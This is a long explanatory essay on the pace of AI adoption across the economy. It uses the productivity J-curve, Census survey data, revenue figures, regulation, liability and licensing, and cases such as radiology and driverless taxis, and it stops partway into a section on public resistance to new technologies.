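Measured productivity fell in the first two years only because ten workers were building something valuable that statisticians don't count as output. From the third year, productivity was overstated because the firm was benefiting from an asset that statisticians don't count as an input. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. In 2021 they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been almost 16 percent higher than the official figure if statisticians had counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software.

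The J-curve's weakness as an argument about AI is that a useless technology would also produce the dip. Anyone can explain disappointing results by saying the gains are still to come. But the theory can be tested, because it predicts that firms that invest early will eventually pull ahead of similar firms that don't. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found some support for this prediction in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). Manufacturers that adopted AI lost productivity at first, but early adopters grew faster over a longer period. The data mostly cover AI from before ChatGPT, such as systems that inspect parts or predict when a machine will break down.

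### Trying AI, relying on it and reorganising around it

Published adoption rates for AI in 2026 range from under 20 to almost 90 percent, largely because surveys measure different things. Trying a tool once, using it every day and rebuilding a firm around it are very different levels of adoption, and the history of electric factories suggests that most of the economic gain comes with rebuilding.

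Many small firms have tried AI but don't use it often. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 88 percent of the small and medium-sized American firms it surveyed had used AI, 74 percent used it at least occasionally, and 44 percent used it frequently. Firms whose sales had grown were nearly twice as likely to use AI frequently as firms with flat sales (57 percent against 29 percent), though about the same share of each group had tried it. The survey can't show whether AI helped firms grow or whether growing firms had more money and reason to use it.

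Far fewer small firms have reorganised around AI than have started using it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had completed the bank's training programme for small businesses. Adoption in this group rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in August 2026, but only 15 percent of all the firms surveyed had fully integrated AI into their core operations. People who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most owners to try new tools, so even 15 percent may be too high for small firms in general.

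How many hours people use AI is more informative than whether they use it. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI and more than two thirds of executives used it regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Even if AI doubled an executive's speed during that time, she would get only about 4 percent more done in a 40-hour week.

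Nine in ten of these executives reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is close to half a percentage point a year, which is also Cowen's guess for the whole economy. But executives may not be good at forecasting this, and they may have had only current tools in mind.

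The most detailed public evidence comes from a special set of questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and early 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function. Of those users, 57 percent had it in three functions or fewer, usually including sales and marketing. Two thirds of users relied on AI only to help people with their tasks, and just 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it.

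Much of the gap between this 18 percent and the 69 percent in the executive survey comes from how the Census Bureau measures AI use. The bureau counts a garage with three employees as much as a bank with thirty thousand. When Bonney and colleagues weighted each firm by its number of employees, the share rose from 18 to 32 percent. The bureau also asks only about the last two weeks. And managers may not know how much their staff use AI, since in 23 percent of firms workers used it for their own tasks, sometimes without the firm having decided to adopt it.

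### When will most firms use AI?

The Census figures are the best series for estimating how fast AI is spreading, because the bureau asks the same question every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the whole series. AI use rose from 17.3 percent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 21.8 percent in late July 2026. The odds that a firm used AI therefore rose from 0.209 to 0.279 in 0.69 years, a factor of about 1.333. The natural logarithm of that factor is 0.287, and dividing it by 0.69 gives a k of 0.416 per year.

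To reach half of all firms, the odds have to rise from 0.279 to 1, and to reach 90 percent, they have to rise to 9. If every firm eventually adopts AI and k stays the same, that takes

ln(1/0.279)/0.416 ≈ 3.1 years and ln(9/0.279)/0.416 ≈ 8.3 years,

so half of American firms would use AI by about August 2029, and 90 percent by late 2034. This would be much faster than electric motors but less than half as fast as hybrid corn in Iowa, where k was about 1.

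Newer figures give earlier dates, because the share had reached 24.6 percent by early October. The table repeats the calculation for different periods in the series, counting the years from the later reading.

| Readings used | k per year | Half of firms | 90 percent of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **17.3% (Nov 2025) to 21.8% (July 2026)** | 0.42 | 3.1 years, August 2029 | 8.3 years, late 2034 |
| **17.3% (Nov 2025) to 24.6% (Oct 2026)** | 0.50 | 2.2 years, end of 2028 | 6.6 years, spring 2033 |
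| **19.5% (May 2026) to 24.6% (Oct 2026)** | 0.71 | 1.6 years, spring 2028 | 4.7 years, mid-2031 |
| **17.3% to 24.6%, with a ceiling of 60%** | 0.61 | 3.2 years, around the start of 2030 | never |

Small errors make a large difference over so short a period. The series is noisy, and fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two surveys in early 2026. If both readings in the table's first row were half a point off, in opposite directions, the wait until half of firms use AI could be anything from 2.4 to 4 years. Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of only about 10 percent for the special questions, and firms that use AI may be more or less willing than others to answer.

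The calculation also assumes that k is constant, and there is little evidence that it is. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg found that growth on an older version of the question rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. A logistic curve with a constant k also steepens, but much less than that when so few firms have adopted. The third row of the table suggests another acceleration in the summer of 2026. If firms adopt a tool when it becomes worth buying, as Griliches's farmers did, k should rise whenever AI improves a lot, so the past year's rate would be a poor guide to the next year's.

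A single logistic curve fitted to today's average AI use probably gives too early a date for 90 percent adoption, because some sectors adopt much faster than others. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use in spring 2026 at about 40 percent in the information sector and 14 percent in retail. Kent Applied finds that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices. Adoption will level off first in the fast sectors, and the slow ones will then determine the last part of the curve.

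Changes in the survey question can also mislead. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that among firms with at least 250 employees, use was about 12 percent under the old wording in September 2025 and about 30 percent under the new one by February 2026. Anyone who joined the two series would see a boom that came mostly from the change of wording. Under the new wording alone, use in these large firms has risen to about 41 percent.

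In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK. Among firms that gave a definite answer, use rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. The new name may have confused people, but nobody has shown that it did. Kent Applied lists 25.0 percent for the following survey, so adoption doesn't seem to have stopped, but the new figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

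We would learn little about the economy even from a correct date for 90 percent adoption, because a firm counts as an AI user if one employee used a chatbot last week for a task as small as writing a slogan. This is like counting factories with at least one electric motor. Reorganising work around AI takes longer, and Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect it to take decades.

### More code but few more releases

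Software firms adopted AI early and use it heavily, so they are the best place to see whether faster workers produce more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied this, and MIT Sloan summarised their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

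Amdahl's law can account for the first drop. If coding took up 36 percent of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30 percent. That share is plausible, since developers also design, test, review and fix software. The calculation is only a rough check, because 180 percent is the upper figure and writing more code isn't the same as writing it faster.

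It is harder to explain with a bottleneck inside the firm why downloads haven't kept up with releases. People have limited time to use software, so a new app may mostly take users from existing ones. The extra releases may also be minor updates, or products that too few people wanted to be worth building before AI made it cheap. In either case, the increase in releases overstates the economic gain, just as the increase in lines of code overstates the increase in releases.

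Faster coding can also create work for later. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. Adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The code stayed more complex and set off more automatic quality warnings, which slowed later changes. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the size of the effect is out of date, but teams that write code faster than they can understand it still have the same problem.

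Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2026 that if AI had made programmers much more productive, the total paid to them would have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. That prediction holds only if cheaper software leads customers to buy so much more that they spend more in total. If software complements work whose productivity grows more slowly, spending on software can fall as programmers become more productive, as Baumol's cost disease implies.

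Two readers of the post gave other reasons for the delay. One pointed out that software engineers had recognised the value of AI agents only about a year earlier, and their employers later still, so most firms had not yet gone through an annual round of reviews and hiring plans. The other imagined using AI to rewrite part of a company's software so that it ran three times as fast. Colleagues might still reject the change, because they would have to understand it, check it and trust the AI that wrote it. These are anecdotes, but both delays could persist however good the AI became.

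### Is revenue growth slowing?

Revenue avoids some of the problems with adoption surveys, because a customer who uses AI heavily usually pays more than one who tries it once. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. In spring 2026 he calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was then growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

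In late August, the case for continued rapid growth still looked strong. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, had grown from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. By November, Hanson was writing that AI companies' revenue had "plateaued", and Patel took the slowdown for granted in his interview with Christiano.

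The figures published in between partly support the sceptics. Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026), which relays reports by the Financial Times and Reuters, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.8 billion in the first quarter, $11.5 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly growth therefore fell from 140 to 46 percent. The same article puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $50 billion at the end of September, when many investors had believed it was $70 billion. Most of that gap came from different ways of counting revenue rather than a sudden loss of customers.

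| Annualised revenue, billions of dollars | Start of 2026 | August | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | about 21 | over 40 | about 50 |
| **Anthropic** | 9 | 65 | about 74 |
| **Both** | 30 | 105 | about 124 |

Anthropic's revenue growth appears to have slowed over the summer by more than its quarterly totals suggest. A rise of 46 percent in a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.6 times in a year, but quarterly totals hide when the growth took place. Second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year, which was roughly the rate in mid-May. By the end of July the annual rate was $65 billion, 41 percent higher. By mid-October it was about $74 billion, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, a further rise of only 14 percent in about the same length of time. These figures come from different sources and may not be exactly comparable.

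OpenAI's revenue appears to have stopped growing, at least briefly. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that the company ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as in September and almost 20 percent below its target for the quarter. The report links this mainly to a weak reception for its new model, GPT-6.2. Clubic's *Accueil mitigé de GPT-6.2* explains that OpenAI's figure adds revenue from current subscriptions to a twelve-month projection of recent usage, so it can change quickly in either direction.

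Both sides can find support in the 2026 figures. Even if neither company grew after these autumn readings, their combined revenue would have risen about fourfold in 2026, not far below the rate in 2025. But about 80 percent of that growth had come by August. Hanson's word fits OpenAI's last two months of published figures better than it fits Anthropic, which told investors that it still expected to reach $110 billion by the end of the year, a rise of nearly half in two and a half months.

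Revenue growth can also slow while use keeps growing. If the price of a task halves and customers buy twice as many, revenue stays flat while use doubles. Huxiu reports that Meta and Microsoft, both important customers of Anthropic, had begun to use more of their own AI tools, and that Chinese developers were competing with cheap open models. AI developers can lose revenue to these alternatives without any customer giving up AI. Anthropic had also chosen to sell less to customers who might use its models' answers to train competing models.

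$124 billion is only about a tenth of one percent of world output, so saturation of the whole economy can't explain the slowdown. More likely, the first large market, programmers, is filling up before a second one of similar size has opened. AI would then spread in many S-curves, one for each kind of work, with a pause whenever the next one starts late. Two flat months at one company are far too little data to distinguish such a pause from a lasting plateau.

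AI companies need customers to adopt the technology quickly enough to cover their spending commitments. OpenAI has reportedly committed to spending about $750 billion on computing power by 2030, according to Clubic, an annual average of well over three times its current yearly revenue. Anthropic is in a stronger position because it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, but Huxiu puts its commitments at more than $518 billion over ten years. If customers take until the 2030s to reorganise around AI, investors will have to cover the shortfall or the companies will have to buy fewer chips, and slow adoption will then start to slow research too.

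## How organisations, professions and regulators set the pace

A hospital can want an AI tool, have the money for it and still be unable to use it. A regulator may have to approve the tool first, an insurer may refuse to cover its mistakes, state law may require a doctor's signature, and the tool may lack information about how that hospital works. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built the best-known case for a slow economic takeoff around obstacles like these in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

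### From invention to diffusion

They separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion here also covers the changes in organisations, laws and habits that wide use requires. Different factors slow each stage. Narayanan lists researchers' herding around fashionable ideas as a limit on invention, and the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably as a limit on products. Learning and safety slow early use, and organisations and laws slow the product's later spread.

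Progress in the early stages also depends on feedback from the later ones. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars have to learn on real roads, and because crashes hurt people, each round of testing can be only somewhat larger than the last. That process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to resemble driving more than chess. If they are right, a laboratory can't quickly develop useful products on its own, however fast it invents new methods.

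They also think benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests memory of the law, while preparing a real case takes judgement and has no answer key. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. They would prefer studies of professionals doing realistic work with and without the tool. The example is old, but AI has increased the amount of code written far more than the amount of software firms release, which suggests that the problem remains.

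Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people adopt AI slowly where errors can do serious harm. Part of their evidence is a list of about 50 systems that make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor say the main reason is safety, because complex models can fail in ways testing doesn't reveal. Their example is a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting that a doctor had spotted the sepsis.

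The sepsis tool gives hospitals good reason to be cautious, but it is poor evidence that they are. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017, and it had not needed a regulator's review. Another explanation for the list of old-fashioned systems is that a newer model may add little when it has only a few columns of data about each person.

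### Approval before use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some software that diagnoses or treats disease. Its review process suits drugs better than software, because developers can update a sepsis predictor every week and a chatbot every day. A tool may no longer exist in the same form when its trial ends (Stanford Medicine, 2025). Administrative software, wellness apps and many systems that advise doctors also fall outside the FDA's authority. A chatbot that offers mental health support can reach millions of people before anyone has shown that it is safe.

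Where a regulator does demand proof, rare errors set a minimum amount of testing. If a tool makes a fatal error once in every N uses, the chance of seeing no such error in n uses is

(1 − 1/N)^n.

If each use of a system has a one in N chance of a fatal error, the chance of seeing none in n uses falls to 5 percent when n is about 3N. To show with 95 percent confidence that fatal errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, a company needs about 30,000 uses without one. A more intelligent system needs just as many, unless the regulator accepts other evidence, such as simulations.

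Legislatures and regulators can remove this barrier. A regulator can change its guidance within months, while a new law usually takes years. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future updates together with the original device, so the maker doesn't have to seek approval again each time it improves the software.

Faster research can shorten drug development only so far, because new drugs still need trials and approval. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes four years of research and then six years of trials and review. If research went ten times as fast, it would take 0.4 years, and the total would fall from ten years to 6.4. Even instant research would leave six years, so AI would have to shorten trials and review to reduce the total further.

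| Years spent on | Without AI | AI helps, same standard of proof | AI helps, regulator accepts earlier signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Finding and enrolling patients** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Treating and following patients** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Planning and analysing trials** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Review** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 10 | 4.15 | 3.15 |

AI could do much of the paperwork and search medical records for suitable trial patients without changing the standard of proof. The last column requires regulators to accept an earlier sign of success, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival. That is riskier, because a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. AI could also choose better drugs to test. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI raised that to one in five, the same number of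 trials would produce twice as many new medicines.

People have moved much faster than this without AI. Pfizer and BioNTech first gave volunteers their candidate Covid-19 vaccines in April 2020, and Britain authorised one of them on 2 December. The companies overlapped the trial phases, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Governments also helped by placing large orders in advance, and the disease was so common that the trial quickly recorded enough infections. A trial of a drug for a dementia that progresses slowly would have neither of these last two advantages.

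### Who pays for mistakes

A tool can be legal and still too risky to rely on. Suppose AI could read a scan without a radiologist and save $20, but made one additional serious error per 20,000 scans, with each error costing $500,000. The errors would cost an average of $25 a scan, so a hospital would keep the radiologist. If the AI made only one such error per 50,000 scans, the average would fall to $10, and the hospital would save money by trusting it. Liability becomes less of a barrier as AI gets more reliable, even if the law doesn't change. But the hospital has to know the error rate, and measuring errors that rare takes well over 100,000 scans.

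Developers can remove much of this barrier by accepting liability in a contract. In 2018 the FDA authorised a test for diabetic eye damage, the first AI system to diagnose a disease without a doctor interpreting the result, and its maker accepted liability for the test's errors. Such an agreement can be signed quickly, but the promise is credible only if the company has enough money to pay claims. Courts may need years to decide who is responsible for a new kind of accident, and insurers have few past claims on which to base their prices.

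Liability can also push people to adopt a technology. In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radio receivers, although few tugs carried them. If AI became clearly better at catching some cancers, a hospital that ignored it might face the same argument.

### Licences and signatures

*Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that about a fifth of American jobs require formal certification. The law can protect the human role by reserving work for licensed people, requiring someone to be present, or requiring a person to make the final decision, supervise the machine or answer for the result. American freight trains must have two crew members, for example, while some European ones run with one. A federal court upheld a North Carolina rule under which a drone operator's maps and models counted as unlicensed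 surveying.

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies the normal-technology argument to law. More than 70 percent of Americans sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit and responding isn't complicated. When the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in New York's response form, it risked breaking the state's ban on practising law without a licence. A judge protected the scheme, but an appeals court removed the protection. An AI system could give the same help to everyone, but it is unclear whether that would be legal. The online document company LegalZoom has faced lawsuits over similar rules since at least 2011. It has had to pay customers and change how it operates, but it has survived, so these rules can raise the cost of a new service without stopping it.

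Where work requires a licence, the licensed person can still use AI. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check a document that once took her two hours to write, she can approve twelve times as many. The gain is much smaller where the law requires her physical presence or her own judgement throughout.

State legislatures, courts and professional boards can loosen these rules, usually over several years and one state at a time. Members of the profession often sit on the boards and may lose income if the rules loosen. But Arizona ended its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in 2021, and in January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI renews some routine prescriptions. Other states are adding requirements. Rinehart reports that seven states passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or payment, and that Rhode Island requires grocery stores to staff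 one checkout for every three self-checkouts.

Abolishing the licences would not necessarily make it cheaper to win a case, because both sides can use AI. Curl and colleagues compare this with the shift to digital documents, which made it easier for lawyers to search the records the other side handed over but also left far more of them to search. In large cases, average litigation costs at America's 200 biggest companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though the evidence doesn't show how much of that rise came from digital records. A human judge would also have more to read if AI let each side file ten times as many arguments.

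### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An experienced hospital scheduler may know which surgeon always runs an hour late and which ward will find a bed if she phones before noon. No manual contains this, and an AI model can't learn it from the internet. The Knight Institute essay argues that AI developers will therefore have to learn from how their systems are used in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation. Privacy rules and trade secrets also keep them from pooling what they learn.

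An organisation can remove this barrier without anyone's permission. It could record how staff handle a few hundred cases and have an AI system work beside them. This might take months for one process and years for a whole hospital. Staff may not cooperate if their knowledge of how the work is done protects their jobs. An AI system that learned a workplace by watching, as a new employee does, would need much less help from them.

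Some practices survive even though everyone involved knows they are outdated. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. The problem is coordination, because no airline or airport can modernise the system alone.

### Ten years of AI in radiology

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to City Journal, the number of FDA-approved AI systems rose from about 40 to more than 1,200 in ten years, and most of them help doctors read scans. But use has lagged behind, and in a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, only about 30 percent of radiologists used AI in their work.

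Demand for radiologists has grown. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of about $520,000, according to Deena Mousa's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025). Narayanan presents a projection that the profession will grow for decades. He adds that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has found a skill at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

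A simpler explanation is that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. In one study that Mousa cites, reading took up 36 percent of radiologists' time, and the rest went to tasks such as advising other doctors and supervising scans. If AI made the reading instant, each radiologist could handle at most 1.56 times as many patients, and doctors might well order enough extra scans to fill the time. The FDA has let through many AI tools, so approval clearly wasn't the main obstacle. Liability, payment and radiologists' other tasks probably mattered more.

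Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Experience in radiology can't yet disprove his claim about the direction, because most approved tools look for one or a few conditions, which is different from reading any scan and writing the whole report. The long-term projections extend past patterns of work, so they can't show how a system with those abilities would affect the profession.

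### Twenty years of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis took much longer to develop than their early demonstrations suggested, then spread quickly once they worked.

| | Milestone |
|---|---|
| **October 2005** | Five driverless cars finish a 212-kilometre desert race |
| **2009** | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| **October 2015** | A blind man rides alone through Austin in a Google car |
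| **December 2018** | Waymo begins charging for rides near Phoenix, with safety drivers |
| **October 2020** | Waymo opens rides without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix |
| **May 2024** | About 50,000 paid rides a week |
| **April 2025** | About 250,000 paid rides a week |
| **Early 2026** | More than 400,000 paid rides a week, in six metropolitan areas |

A public service without drivers came fifteen years after the desert race, but paid rides then increased eightfold in less than two years. They are still a tiny share of the market, since Uber alone arranges more than 200 million trips a week worldwide, including deliveries. In 2025 Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* noted that Waymo's taxis still didn't carry passengers on freeways or in snow. Waymo opened freeway rides in three areas that November.

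Most of the delay came from making the cars reliable, and proving that they are safe is slow for a similar reason. About one person dies for every 148 million kilometres that Americans drive. By the 3N rule, a company would need to drive about three times that distance, or 440 million kilometres, without a death to show that its cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 kilometres an hour would need more than twelve years to do this, while three thousand cars, roughly Waymo's fleet at the end of 2025, would need five months. Evidence about rare accidents therefore builds up slowly at first and much faster once a service has grown, provided the software doesn't change too much in the meantime.

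Regulators had less to do with the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the regulators' approach as light, though companies knew they could lose their licences. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service the next year. Uber had already sold its self-driving unit, whose test car had killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safer companies did better commercially. Four companies are too few to prove this, but bold adopters did not get ahead of cautious ones in this industry.

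AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the two decades spent developing self-driving cars show how inefficiently today's AI learns, not how fast learning can be. This is a strong reply about capability, since an AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager might need few test drives. But examiners can license a teenager after a short test because they already know roughly how people behave on the road, and they would have no such assurance about a new kind of driver.

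### When the rules themselves move

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for uses it considers high-risk, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

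The delay makes AI cheaper to use in these areas for now, which should speed up adoption. It can also slow adoption by leaving buyers unsure what the rules will eventually require. Suppose a bank is considering a new credit-scoring system and sees a 50 percent chance that the final rules will force an €8 million redesign. The expected extra cost of buying now is €4 million. If waiting would cost only €2 million in lost savings, the bank will wait. If the chance of a redesign were 20 percent, the expected cost would be €1.6 million and the bank would buy now. A clear and fairly strict rule can therefore lead to faster adoption than a lenient one that might change. It is too early to tell which effect is larger in Europe.

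### What the critics say

*AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates its own research. "AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts gradual improvement from year to year. The two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025.

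Critics say that people can use general-purpose software without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. A hospital has to buy a sepsis predictor, install it and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without any of that. AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace.

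Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 percent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Much of doctors' other use of AI was for routine work such as transcribing notes. The 12 percent figure is so far from the other survey's figure for doctors that the two surveys must have differed in their questions or in the kinds of doctor they reached. Both also predate today's models, so neither shows how much medicine now depends on AI.

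The critics have a stronger point about who needs to adopt AI for a takeoff to begin. AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. An AI company needs no licence to use its own model for research, and it already employs the people who understand the model best. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that AI can't overcome external limits by improving its own design. That is a good answer about the economy, but it doesn't show that a capability takeoff would be slow. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they concede an exception for misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

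Another objection is that the thesis assumes AI will remain a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people assisted by AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that this comparison makes their claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human team. It gives the example of chess, where former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of people and computers from 1998. By about 2013, the human partner no longer added anything.

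Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as unusual because fast calculation decides the game. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't clearly refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had already made about an earlier test. They also argue that people should choose to keep control of AI, and they expect companies to do so because unreliable AI is bad for business. In a footnote to the guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI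 achieves recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's faster progress since then makes that concession more important.

The last objection is that earlier technologies spread slowly because they needed expensive equipment. Factories had to wait for power stations and families had to save up for a computer, whereas anyone with a phone can use AI today. *AI is Not Normal Technology* therefore compares AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years rather than decades.

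Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They note that people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper, whereas new AI abilities reach everyone at once. But they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, since people still have to learn to use AI well and organisations still have to change around it. The slow redesign of factories around electric motors supports their view. Their argument is weaker for new firms, which have no old way of working to replace. A law firm that opens next year could organise all its work around AI from the start, but it would still need licensed lawyers.

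## Public resistance and deliberate slowing

Most of the rules that slow AI in hospitals and courts are older than the technology. But people also slow technologies on purpose, usually because they expect to be worse off with them. In 2026, some AI developers slowed their own work for a different reason: they feared losing control of it.

### When resistance succeeds

Suppose a machine saves a million customers £1 a year each and costs a thousand workers £500 a year each. In total, the customers gain twice as much as the workers lose. But few customers would go to a meeting over £1, while a worker may spend months fighting for £500. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that people who lose out in the market because of a technology therefore turn to politics, where a small, determined group can defeat a larger group that cares less about the outcome.

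People resist a technology because its losses fall heavily on them, but to win they usually need a way to block it, such as a court order, a bloc of votes in parliament or control of a port that ships must use. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that workers have mostly resisted machines that replaced them, not machines that helped them do more, and that the outcome depended on which side the government took.

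Calestous Juma found in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) that people fear losing their income or way of life more than they fear novelty. In one of his cases, American dairy farmers won a federal tax on margarine in 1886, and many states banned margarine coloured to look like butter. Manufacturers sold it white, with a packet of dye for customers to mix in at home. The farmers' resistance changed the product's form but didn't stop its sale. Resistance can also delay a technology or move it somewhere else, and these outcomes have very different effects on takeoff.

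### Threshing machines and power looms

In 1830 English farm labourers began smashing threshing machines, which had taken over much of their winter work. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They located machines through newspaper advertisements for farm sales and equipment, and compared those locations with records of about 3,000 incidents. Riots were roughly twice as likely in parishes with threshing machines.

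That comparison could mislead if farmers bought machines where labour relations were already bad. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where farmers would adopt them. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop the machines threshed best, so it made adoption more likely regardless of labour relations. The link between machines and riots remained. It was weaker where labourers could find other jobs, and stronger where the enclosure of common land had made them poorer. The method isn't conclusive, since wheat districts may have had more winter unemployment even without machines, but the weaker link where other jobs were available makes the explanation hard to dismiss.

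The courts hanged 19 rioters and transported about 500 to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. Labour was cheap, so the machines saved many farmers too little money to justify the risk of arson.

The Luddites broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816 but failed to stop its spread. Manufacturers had much to gain from their machines, and the government sided with them, sending about 12,000 troops and making machine-breaking punishable by death. Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 twenty years later.

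### Nuclear power and modified crops

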